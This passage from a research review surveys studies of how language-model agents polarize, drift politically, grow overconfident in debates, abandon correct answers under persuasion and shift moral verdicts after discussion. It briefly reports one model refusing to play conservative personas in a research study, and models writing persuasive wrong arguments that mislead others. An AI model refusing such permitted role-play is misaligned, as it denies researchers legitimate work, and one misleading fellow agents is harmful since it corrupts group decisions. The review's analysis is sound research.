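Two camps persisted only when members chose their own partners. When Piao and colleagues imposed a random or fixed network instead, one camp came to dominate. This fits the earlier simulations. Chuang and colleagues paired their personas at random and saw them converge, while Ohagi's formula kept opponents apart. Runs with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 also produced polarization.

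#### Why the left-leaning camp was larger

In the main runs, the left-leaning camp was consistently larger. To find out why, the researchers paired members who already agreed and had one persuade the other of their shared view. Right-leaning members occasionally switched to the left, but the reverse never happened. Members also contradicted their assigned positions. For example, one assigned to be neutral wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic party.

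The researchers then added a self-check in which each member compared its messages and opinions with its current position and rewrote anything inconsistent. Two camps still formed, but now they were about equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarization results from interaction rather than from the model's political leaning.

That conclusion is more convincing about the existence of two camps than about their equal size. Telling a right-leaning member to stay consistent with its position also makes it less likely to leave its camp. The equal camps therefore show that the researchers needed an extra instruction to hold back the model's leaning.

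#### What made the camps less extreme

Members became more extreme after talking to allies more radical than themselves. Those who moved furthest had accumulated more arguments for their side, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. Meeting opponents sometimes had the same effect, but the evidence is limited. On two of the three issues, every figure for these meetings is based on fewer than 70 interactions.

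Piao and colleagues tested five interventions on a population that had already split over party allegiance. Instructing members to be open to persuasion reduced polarization by 11.8% within five steps. Adding prominent members who sent everyone neutral messages reduced it by 8.8%. When the program let members hear only moderate opponents, all contact within camps stopped, but polarization fell by only about 2%. Assigning partners at random or encouraging members to seek out different views also had very small effects.

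Random contact can prevent two lasting camps from forming, but it does little in the short term once they exist. By then, each member has a position and has accumulated reasons for it, and a few messages from the other side are not enough to change either.

The size of these reductions depends on an unusual measure. Piao and colleagues score the five positions from -2 to +2 and define polarization as the average distance from neutral:

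Σ |k| × f_k,

where f_k is the share of members at position k. A population split evenly between the two extremes scores 2, and so does a population that unanimously holds one extreme. A lower score therefore means that positions became more moderate, and the camps may have stayed just as separate. The reported error bars also treat successive steps of one simulation as separate observations, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers reran the whole population.

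### Why opposed camps might move apart

Limited contact explains how two camps can survive. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that distrust makes opponents push each other further away, which limited contact does not explain. In the paper's mathematical model, each member of the population has opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions and an estimate of how much it can trust every other member.

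Distrust can reverse the effect of a message. An undecided member who hears "yes" from a source that is right 70% of the time should become 70% confident in "yes", but only 30% confident if the source is right 30% of the time. Political questions have no answer key, so the members in the model judge a source partly by whether they agree with it. Agreement builds trust, which gives the source more influence and leads to more agreement. Disagreement likewise reduces trust and leads to more disagreement, so the simulated populations divide into two camps even when no member has any prejudice about groups.

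Caticha and colleagues checked whether a language model changes its mind in this way. In 550 tests with invented facts, they showed the model another analyst's record on twenty questions, then that analyst's conclusion. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction 94.7% of the time. In 712 further tests, its trust in a speaker who agreed or disagreed with it moved in the predicted direction 86.0% of the time.

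In El and colleagues' groups, by contrast, members usually moved slightly toward neighbours labelled unfriendly. The two results are compatible if models move away from a source only when they have a reason to think it is wrong, such as a poor record, and don't treat an unfriendly label as such a reason.

Some models hardly respond to opponents. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had populations of 100 members debate a philosophical puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Half the members strongly agreed at the start and half strongly disagreed, and the researchers varied how much the network connected like-minded members. Members running on Llama 3.2 3B drifted toward agreement, but more slowly when they mostly met members who shared their view. Members running on Gemma 3 4B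 stayed split about half and half on every network.

Cau and colleagues then told members how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Gemma's members now changed their opinions too, mostly where the network mixed the two sides. Llama's members came to agree that the ship was the same even when only 10% of them started with that view, unless the network was completely segregated. If they had followed the majority, they would have reached the opposite conclusion, so this looks like directional drift toward agreement.

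### Like-minded pairs that change sides

In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) paired two copies of a model, instructed both to hold the same strongly liberal or strongly conservative view, and had them exchange 20 messages. They planned 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and side, using nine models and eight US political topics. A separate language model classified the position in each message. If it detected a change, the program updated the speaker's instructions to match the new position.

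All the models showed some drift, mostly from conservative to liberal. GPT-4o moved most on healthcare, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 moved most on legalizing marijuana. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives, so its results cover only liberal pairs. For many combinations of model and topic, usually only one of the two copies changed sides, so imitation can't fully explain the drift. The drift didn't depend much on group size. When conservative personas running on Mixtral discussed climate change, at least one expressed a liberal position in 92% of pairs, 96% of groups of five and 86% of groups of ten. Telling the personas to be very protective of their views made no difference.

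When Coppolillo and colleagues gave the same personas a questionnaire, most models answered as instructed. The researchers conclude that questionnaires miss a bias that appears in conversation. They are probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the difference between the two, because the questionnaire score averages single answers while the conversation score uses the largest deviation in the whole exchange. If the classifier wrongly detected a change in 2% of messages at random, about a third of 20-message conversations would contain at least one false change.

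Random errors would not favour one political direction, so they can't explain the mostly leftward drift. But the choice of classifier affects how one-sided the drift looks. In 100 of the Mixtral conversations about climate change, the original classifier detected liberal drift in 92% of conservative pairs and conservative drift in none of the liberal pairs. When a Gemini classifier was applied to the same conversations, the corresponding figures were 93% and 30%.

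This experiment also couldn't have detected group polarization, because every pair started at one end of the scale and its members had no room to become more extreme. The questionnaire was the only test without a partner, so the drift could have come either from writing about a view at length or from reading a partner's defense of it.

### A direct test of group polarization

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes a test modelled on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiments with people. Four group members rated a question 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -3 to +3, so their average was 1.5. They discussed the question until they agreed and then gave individual ratings again. Group polarization would have pushed the average above 1.5.

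Over 24 runs with three models, the average instead fell by 0.09 points. Single runs varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.56), but 24 runs are enough to make an average rise of more than about 0.15 points unlikely. The members mostly compromised, and the final average was between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs.

The researchers then added instructions based on explanations of polarization in people. They compared runs with and without each instruction, keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

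| Instruction to members | Change in the shift (points) | Reliable effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Favour arguments they have not heard before | +0.19 | No |
| Say what they actually think | +0.09 | No |
| Treat the question as one of fact | -0.03 | No |
| Care about the question | -0.08 | No |
| Avoid being the one who holds the group up | -0.23 | Yes |

Only one instruction had a reliable effect, and the researchers had expected it to reduce polarization. None of the four instructions they expected to increase polarization reliably did so.

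The ratings may have stayed near the middle because a member has little to learn from another copy of the same model. The experiment didn't give members different arguments in advance, which would have tested this. A less likely explanation is that the discussions were too short for arguments to accumulate. Without an added instruction, a run averaged 2.5 speaking turns, so in a typical run at least one of the four members never spoke. But when members were told to say what they actually think, the average rose to 6.2 turns and the ratings still stayed near the middle. The requirement to agree doesn't fully explain the result either, because Moscovici and Zavalloni also asked their groups to agree, and those groups became more extreme.

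### Why the results differ

The five main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | What members were like | Whom they met | What the researchers measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Detailed personas | Random partners | Average and spread | Movement toward the accepted answer |
| Ohagi | A position and a reason | More extreme allies, to a varying degree | Share at each position | Agreement in open groups, often two extremes in closed ones |
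| Piao and colleagues | A position only | Partners they chose | Size of camps and distance from neutral | Two camps |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | A strong political view | An ally | Largest change of position | Drift, mostly from conservative to liberal |
| *Exploring Causal Mechanisms* | A rating on the same side as the others | The whole group | Change in the average | Compromise |

Whether a population agrees or splits depends mostly on the choice of partners, but it also depends on the underlying model, as the contrast between Llama and Gemma shows.

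#### Separating persuasion from the model's default

When two opponents move closer together, either could have persuaded the other, or both could be returning to the position that the model takes by default. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, estimated how much each process contributes. Leaving out some smaller terms and the fading of each effect over time, their equation for a member at position x with a partner at position y is

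change in x = a(y − x) + c(d − x),

where d is the model's default position, a is the strength of the partner's influence and c is the strength of the pull toward the default.

Suppose two members start at -2 and +2, and the default is +1.5. If they move only toward each other (persuasion, with a = 0.2), they reach -1.2 and +1.2. If they move only toward the default (drift, with c = 0.4), they reach -0.6 and +1.8. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2.4 in both cases, so a researcher who tracked only the gap couldn't tell persuasion from drift. The average distinguishes them because it stays at 0 under persuasion and rises to 0.6 under drift.

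Brockers and colleagues fitted the full equation to five-round conversations between pairs of models. They used six models, 12 statements on subjects from vaccination to pizza, and every combination of five starting positions. The default was the best single predictor of opinion change for all six models. For GPT-4o-mini and a version of Grok 4.1, the partner's influence tended to be at least as strong as the default's, but these two models changed their opinions the least overall. Opinions changed mostly in the first round or two.

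The researchers also asked about the opposite of each statement, such as whether climate change is *not* an important issue. Llama 3.1 8B tended strongly to agree with either version, while Qwen2.5 7B tended slightly to disagree. A similar tendency in Llama 3.2 might explain why the members of its population came to agree about the ship. A researcher who asks a political question in only one form could easily mistake this tendency for a political leaning.

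#### Spread and separation

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, shows that whether a simulated society looks polarized can depend on the measure. In 991 simulations of 100-member societies, Bin Tareaf varied the members' personalities and recorded both how widely their opinions differed and how far they separated into camps. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but less separation, so they look more polarized by the first measure and less polarized by the second. Members of societies with similar personalities agreed more and had less contact with opposing views.

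Personality traits also changed each other's effects. Making members more open to new experiences increased polarization in disagreeable societies and reduced it in agreeable ones. Changing one trait at a time in a simulation could therefore produce either result, depending on the members' initial personalities.

Bin Tareaf also gave the members estimation and decision tasks with known answers. None of the polarization measures predicted worse performance. Societies with more contact across camps were more accurate, but the societies compared also had different mixes of personality, so the contact may not be the cause.

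### What personas show

A persona's opinions depend on the instructions, the model's own leaning, and the model's idea of how such a person would think and talk. The instructions are easy to identify, but the other two are hard to separate because the model learned both in training.

The leaning shows most clearly when personas with opposite instructions move in the same direction. Chuang and colleagues' personas moved toward the accepted answer even when they had no contact with anyone, and the pairs in the experiments by Piao and colleagues switched sides in only one direction. Behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, such as the members' preference for their own camp, may come from how the model represents people. Training text about American politics includes many accounts of partisans who avoid and dislike each other, and a model may reproduce that pattern when it plays a partisan.

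The conservative personas may have drifted because of a leaning in the models, or because Coppolillo and colleagues wrote them to be more uniform than real conservatives. In the polls they cite, 55% of US conservatives think marijuana should be legal, so the personas played by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 may have been moving toward a more typical conservative view when they gave up their opposition to it. That explanation works less well for GPT-4o, whose personas drifted most on healthcare. Only 30% of conservatives think the government should ensure that everyone has healthcare, so a leaning in the model is more plausible there.

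The models' leaning can also change with the language they use. When Ohagi ran the doctorate discussion in English, members often came to favour a doctorate, but in Japanese they often settled on neutrality. Ohagi suggests that the models absorbed a cultural difference, since fewer people complete a doctorate in Japan than in the United States. If so, a model's apparent view partly reflects the people who wrote its training text in that language.

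Further training can make a persona more stable. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each of five positions. The trained models held their assigned positions better, including strong denial, which models given a position only through a prompt had tended to abandon. But a model trained this way may reproduce the habits of those Telegram users, who may not resemble the wider public.

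Showing that a simulation resembles human society requires data from people. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) attributed the camps to a systematic similarity between humans and language models in an earlier version of *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. The published version claims only that the simulated patterns are consistent with those observed in people, and it presents the results of the interventions as hypotheses to test. This narrower claim fits the evidence better because the left-leaning camp in the main runs was larger than in real populations, and the camps matched the real balance only after the researchers added the self-check.

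How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. If a researcher wants to predict how voters will respond to a policy, the model's own leaning would distort the prediction. When a committee of models is used to judge the policy, the models usually have no personas, so their own leaning is the most important thing to measure.

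## Do models told to oppose each other harden their positions or give way?

A model's reply in an argument can contain a comment on the other side's message, an estimate of its own confidence, and an answer to the question. Each can change while the others stay the same, so the same exchange can look like conflict, concession or agreement depending on which part one reads. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes an exchange between the models GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling about the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Both began by choosing "completely disagree". Terra, under instructions to be hostile, attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right, but labelled its attack as strong agreement because it shared Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections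 and rewrote its explanation, but kept its choice.

Experiments that measure hardening and giving way separately find both. Models told to oppose each other become more confident, and on opinion questions they rarely change their answers, however harshly they argue. But many models abandon a correct answer after reading one well-written argument for a wrong one.

### Both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy motions, using ten models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each debate, one model had to defend the motion and a different one to oppose it. Each wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately stated its estimated chance of winning. The two sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so each gave its first estimate before reading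 any opposing argument.

Across the 60 debates, debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. Only one side can win each debate, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50% at every stage. By the end, the average estimate was 33 points too high.

In a single debate, two sensible debaters could both put their chances of winning somewhat above 50%, because each has just written a speech that the other has not yet read. This can't raise the average over many debates, since some of those speeches will be worse than the debaters expected. The averages are therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence than another of Prasad and Nguyen's results, that both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

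Models' average confidence also rose when they argued against copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. Part of that rise may be a correction by two models that began well below 50% (Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%), but their return to 50% would account for only about two of the seven points.

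People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although individual estimates varied far more than the models' did. Writing speeches for one side may raise confidence, much as repeatedly stating a view made students more extreme in Brauer and colleagues' experiment. When the prompt also asked models to consider why their opponent might win, their average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%, which fits that explanation.

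These figures measure how sure a model was of winning, not how sure it was that the motion was right. The models argued for assigned sides and couldn't switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have changed their minds.

### Hostile replies and unchanged answers

Qian's experiment let models change their answers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each member first chose one of the survey's options and explained why, and then the members replied to one another for four or five turns.

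Before each turn, the program gave the member a friendly instruction (look for common ground), a hostile one (test every position and don't agree without a substantive reason), or no instruction about tone. Along with its reply, the member recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose. The other members saw only the reply.

Tone had a large effect on expressed agreement. Members told to be friendly strongly agreed with the message in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for members told to be hostile. An outside model that read the replies without seeing their agreement labels chose the same label in 82% to 92% of cases, so the hostile members' replies did express less agreement.

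Hostility seldom produced outright opposition. Members strongly disagreed in only 9 of 7,797 replies. In hostile turns between two copies of Terra, most replies expressed qualified agreement, and 12.0% leaned toward disagreement. That share was 43.7% in the two-member debates between models from different developers.

Members kept the same option from their first answer to their last in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Mixing models from different developers changed how much the members disagreed in their replies, but not how often they changed their answers.

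That stability would mean little if the members had agreed from the start, and many probably had. Without any instruction about tone, 64.7% to 92.4% of replies already expressed strong agreement. Qian therefore returned to 300 points in the mixed pairs' recorded debates and privately instructed one member to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The table compares the other member's response with the one it gave at the same point in the original debate.

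| The other member's response | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with the message | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leaned toward disagreeing with it | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its chosen option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Changed its written conclusion | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Members mostly responded to opposition by opposing in return. The opposition had almost no effect on their choices, though it had some effect on their reasons. Qian asked the two open-weight models to rate their own earlier explanations on a seven-point scale after reading either a real objection or neutral filler of about the same length. For Qwen, the most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. Inkling's rating usually stayed at the top of the scale.

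The tone of a transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether the discussion changed anyone's choice. Members may object often only because they were told to, and a friendly exchange may contain no persuasion because the members agreed from the start. Explicit concessions are more informative. When members strongly agreed with a message that had pushed back against them, they also switched options every time in the committees of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. Readers need each member's choice from before and after the discussion to tell whether it changed.

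### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Qian's members kept their answers, whereas groups answering factual questions often became unanimous after one round. The difference may depend partly on how clearly a member is shown its earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then either gave it no advice or told it that another model, which was fictitious and had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. The second prompt showed Gemma its first answer in half of the trials and hid it in the other half.

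When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials if it couldn't see that answer and in 39.2% if it could. Kumaran and colleagues also compared its changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct response to new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. Its confidence should fall to

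(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lost on average 2.58 times as much confidence as the rule prescribes. A loss of that size would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch. With its first answer visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight, but seeing the answer added about 21 points of confidence. The two effects together would leave the model at about 67%, and it would stay with its answer for partly the wrong reason.

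Gemma gave supporting advice nearly the correct weight, so its behavior wasn't simply confirmation bias. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. The balance between them could explain why the same model seems to hold its position in one protocol and give way in another. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, for instance, each agent could see everyone's latest choice except its own, which should have made it easier to sway.

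Qian's measurements also suggest that a model becomes more confident in an answer after stating it. Before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9%. Once the transcript included its answer, the probability was 93.0%, and later messages barely changed it. Qian took these measurements with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the increase may partly reflect reasoning the model had done before it chose.

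### Giving up a correct answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often a written argument alone makes a model abandon a correct answer, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They first instructed a model to write a short argument for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument, said only that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. They did not express disapproval or claim to be experts.

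Every model gave up some correct answers, but the rates varied widely. Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 97.3%. Longer arguments clearly affected the rate only for two of the smaller Qwen models. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that copies gave a response more weight when they took it for their own earlier opinion.

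In a further test, the models read arguments written by other models. Which model read the argument explained 77% of the variation in how often answers changed, and which model wrote it explained 12%. The models that were hardest to persuade also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. When Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the most effective argument for each question, GPT-5.1 had written more of them than any other model. A model that resists bad arguments may therefore also be the one most able to mislead the other members of a committee.

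#### Moral disputes and mathematics

On average, models lost 80.8% of their correct answers in moral disputes, 74.7% in professional law and 20.9% in elementary mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because a mathematical problem has one answer that a reader can derive, so a false argument for another option must contain a mistake the reader can find. Moral and legal questions depend more on interpretation, which makes it easier to build a plausible case for a different option. In line with this, models were more willing to write the wrong argument in the subjects where answers changed most.

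Moral content is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also gave up 72.1% of their correct answers on human aging and 69.2% on virology. Those questions have definite answers, but a reader who doesn't know the fact usually can't work it out from the question. Models seem less likely to give up an answer they can check.

Lucky guesses could also contribute. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, but it has little basis for defending its answer. Models that used more hedging words in their first response were more likely to change it. Lucky guesses would be more common in subjects where the models were weaker.

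The questions on moral disputes have an answer key, and many are about what a particular philosopher argued. A changed answer may therefore reflect a weak grasp of the ethics literature rather than a change of moral view. Experiments in which models give their own verdicts on dilemmas test for such a change more directly.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

Models in *Who Flips?* gave up about half of their correct answers on average, whereas Qian's members changed about one choice in twenty. Three easily swayed models raise that average considerably. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning, while Qian's members reasoned before replying. Training may also leave models with less doubt about an opinion question on girls' education than about a difficult virology question.

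*Who Flips?* also has no reflection control. This matters most for the stable models, because their rates are not far above the rates Hao and colleagues got from GPT-4o on one test just by asking again. Nobody has tested opinion and factual questions with the same procedure and the same models, so we can't tell from these results which kind of answer is easier to change.

### When giving way is the right response

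Because *Who Flips?* begins with correct answers, every change it records is a mistake. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) tested a debate in which giving way could help. Two models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One gave an answer, and the other looked for flaws in it but could agree. If they disagreed, the first could defend its answer or concede, and the second then had a final reply.

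One question was whether talent affects effort, given that both help students get into an elite institution and that the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. DeepSeek answered yes. Qwen replied that selection alone produces this pattern, since less talented students must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek correctly conceded.

When the models disagreed at first, the exchange corrected answers far more often than it spoiled them. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen's from 84.2% to 89.4%. Some of this gain may come from reconsideration alone, which Vamosi didn't test separately. But the arguments also gave the models something to check, as the knights-and-knaves puzzles did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

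Confidence did little to distinguish good concessions from bad ones. Models stayed as confident as before when they defended their answers, and when they switched, they were often more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one. Vamosi's instructions encouraged the models to be confident, which may have exaggerated this pattern, but confidence also rose in the policy debates, which had no such instruction.

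How often models change their answers doesn't show whether the changes help. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and groups of Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but the Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and the Claude groups only 2.2%. Across 6,925 debates with various models, keeping every initial majority would have preserved 251 correct verdicts but prevented 804 corrections.

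Instructions about how readily to agree can affect whether models hold their positions or give way. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) gave debaters one of eight instructions, ranging from being independent and willing to disagree to being agreeable even when that makes answers less accurate. Groups of only very agreeable debaters did worst. Groups that mixed agreeable and disagreeable debaters did best, perhaps because one debater has to keep defending a disputed answer and another has to be willing to accept it.

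Yao and colleagues also tracked debates that began with at least one member right and another wrong. They counted a "disagreement collapse" whenever the members did not all end with the right answer. On common-sense questions, this happened in 86% of such debates between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and in 49% of those among three copies. The term is a little misleading, because it covers cases where a wrong member refused to give in as well as cases where a correct member did, so two members who kept disagreeing would count as a collapse.

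### Pressure from one side

Influence can have a different effect when it meets no opposition. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy played 3,309 personas, each based on a respondent to a US social survey, and the other tried to make one of each persona's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was and how far it would go to support it, and kept these questions out of the conversation. In matched control conversations, the partner discussed the same belief neutrally.

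The personas became more extreme than in the controls, whether the partner reinforced a belief that already mattered to them or promoted one they had considered unimportant. Reinforcing an existing belief had the larger effect, which also spread to a related belief. Answers about an unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable, so the personas weren't just giving higher ratings to everything. Two other open models showed the same general pattern.

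The comparison between existing and new beliefs is imperfect because the two sets differ in subject. The important beliefs were about things like satisfying work and financial hardship, while the unimportant ones included whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Few people would go to great lengths over a belief like that, however persuasive their partner. The gap existed when the conversations began, but it widened as they went on.

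Llama-3.1-8B also gave up 97.3% of its correct answers in *Who Flips?*, so the size of the effect may not carry over to models that change their answers less easily. The change was in how the model portrayed a person. Seckin and colleagues didn't test whether the model would keep the more extreme position when given counterarguments, and they say the results are not evidence about people.

The personas responded much like Ohagi's agents, which also heard mostly from more extreme agents on their own side. In the direct test of group polarization, the like-minded members were not told to push one another further, and they compromised. In these experiments, models became more extreme under steady pressure in one direction, but not from sharing an opinion alone.

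## How does deliberation change models' moral verdicts?

Models can change one another's moral verdicts even when none of them has a side to defend. After copies of one model discussed whether to harm one person to benefit several, they judged the harm more acceptable than a copy that answered alone did. In some other experiments, the verdict depended on which model spoke first. In others, five different models settled on firmer rules than people's answers show.

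### Harming one person to help others

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models on dilemmas on which utilitarians and deontologists disagree. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good.

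In the solo condition, one copy of a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree on a rating. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. It had been told the others would not see this rating, so it had no need to go along with the group just to reach agreement. The researchers compared these private ratings with those from the solo condition.

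In one dilemma, an enemy doctor tells a parent to choose one of two children for fatal experiments, and will take both if the parent refuses. Two copies of a model discussed whether choosing was acceptable, and their first six ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The first copy emphasized the horror of the choice. The second replied that the parent was acting under coercion to save one child, but also mentioned the lasting trauma for the family. In its next message, the second copy described the trauma as something people can recover from. Neither copy defended the initial low rating.

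Keshmirian and colleagues separated personal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm directly, from impersonal ones. In one example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease. Poisoning the patient would be personal, while pressing a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life would be impersonal. In their conference results, discussion raised ratings in personal dilemmas (coefficient 0.635) but made no detectable difference in impersonal ones (-0.023).

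The coefficient is a change in log-odds, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^0.635, or about 1.9. (The first version of the paper had a coefficient of 0.594, or a multiplier of about 1.8.) If a lone copy rated an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, a copy that had discussed it would do so about 45% of the time.

| Model | Coefficient | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
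|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 shifted reliably only in groups of three or more. The pooled coefficient is lower than most of the figures in the table, probably because it combines models whose solo ratings differ. The regression has no term for the shared conversation, so it treats ratings from the same discussion as more independent than they are and overstates how certain the result is. But this omission does not as easily explain why all six models shifted in the same direction.

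#### Discussion or longer thought

As a control for reflection, Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model repeatedly criticize and revise its own reasoning. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, this self-debate produced no significant shift, which would suggest that the exchange between members causes the shift in groups. But the summary gives no figure, and it describes another of the paper's positive coefficients as a reversal, so this result is less certain than the main one.

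The researchers also varied which models they paired. Pairs of the same model accepted more harm than lone models (coefficient 0.29), while pairs of different models accepted less (-0.30). Pairs of models of different sizes accepted much more (1.40), so mixing models is not enough to remove the shift.

In another test, Keshmirian and colleagues told each copy which moral theory to reason from. Two deontologists moved toward accepting harm between the first round and the joint verdict, perhaps because their ratings started so low that they could hardly fall. A deontologist paired with a utilitarian moved toward rejecting harm.

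Ratings in the wartime discussion crossed the neutral point, so this was directional drift rather than group polarization. Polarization would have pushed a starting rating of 2 further down. But these variations show that the drift depends on who is in the group, and that discussion doesn't pull every group toward utilitarian verdicts.

#### Three possible causes

A group might accept more harm because it gives more weight to consequences, gives less weight to moral norms, or is more willing to act in general. Psychologists separate these causes with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It uses four types of dilemma, and each cause produces a different pattern of answers across them.

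| Best outcome comes from | Norm requires | Only consequences count | Only norms count | Always favours acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Acting | Act | Act | Act |
| Acting | Not acting | Act | Don't act | Act |
| Not acting | Not acting | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| Not acting | Acting | Don't act | Act | Act |

A dilemma about killing one person to save several is normally of the second type, where all three causes would raise the rating, so we need the other rows to distinguish the causes. Marta Rokosz and colleagues used this method on people and found that discussion made groups more sensitive to consequences but didn't change their respect for norms or their reluctance to act.

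Deliberation changed different models' verdicts in different ways. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, groups of Llama 3.3 favoured the best outcome even when achieving it broke a norm, while groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to endorse beneficial action. GPT-4.1 groups gave more weight to outcomes and to impartial concern for everyone. Qwen2.5 hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas. Gemma 3 became more utilitarian only when the act respected moral norms. That is odd, because Gemma 3 also shifted most in the personal dilemmas, where the act that does the most good usually breaks a norm.

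A second test used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartial concern for others separately from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. Keshmirian and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that discussion made the models more impartial overall, but their model-by-model figures show impartiality falling significantly in three models and acceptance of instrumental harm rising in five. If the signs in that table are reversed, as they seem to be in some neighbouring results, groups became more impartial and less willing to use people as means, which would give the opposite explanation of the shift.

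The two versions also describe GPT-4.1 differently. In the first, it mostly follows rules but makes exceptions when the benefit is large, while in the later poster it is an impartial utilitarian. The evidence that groups shifted is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they shifted.

Explanations from human psychology don't account for the models' shift. An earlier experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues linked the human shift to lower anxiety, as if sharing a decision made it easier to endorse harm. Language models have no obvious counterpart to that relief. In the model study, the researchers also checked the models' arguments for features associated with utilitarian judgment in people, such as how emotional or abstract the language is. These features did not explain the change in ratings.

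#### Why the shift is not automatically an error

Keshmirian and colleagues treat the shift as a safety risk, citing the example of medical assistants that endorse harming a patient. A committee that approved of poisoning the infectious patient would contradict medical ethics and the law. But in the wartime dilemma, refusing to choose saves neither child, so someone could reasonably think the parent deserved the later rating of 5 more than the initial 2.

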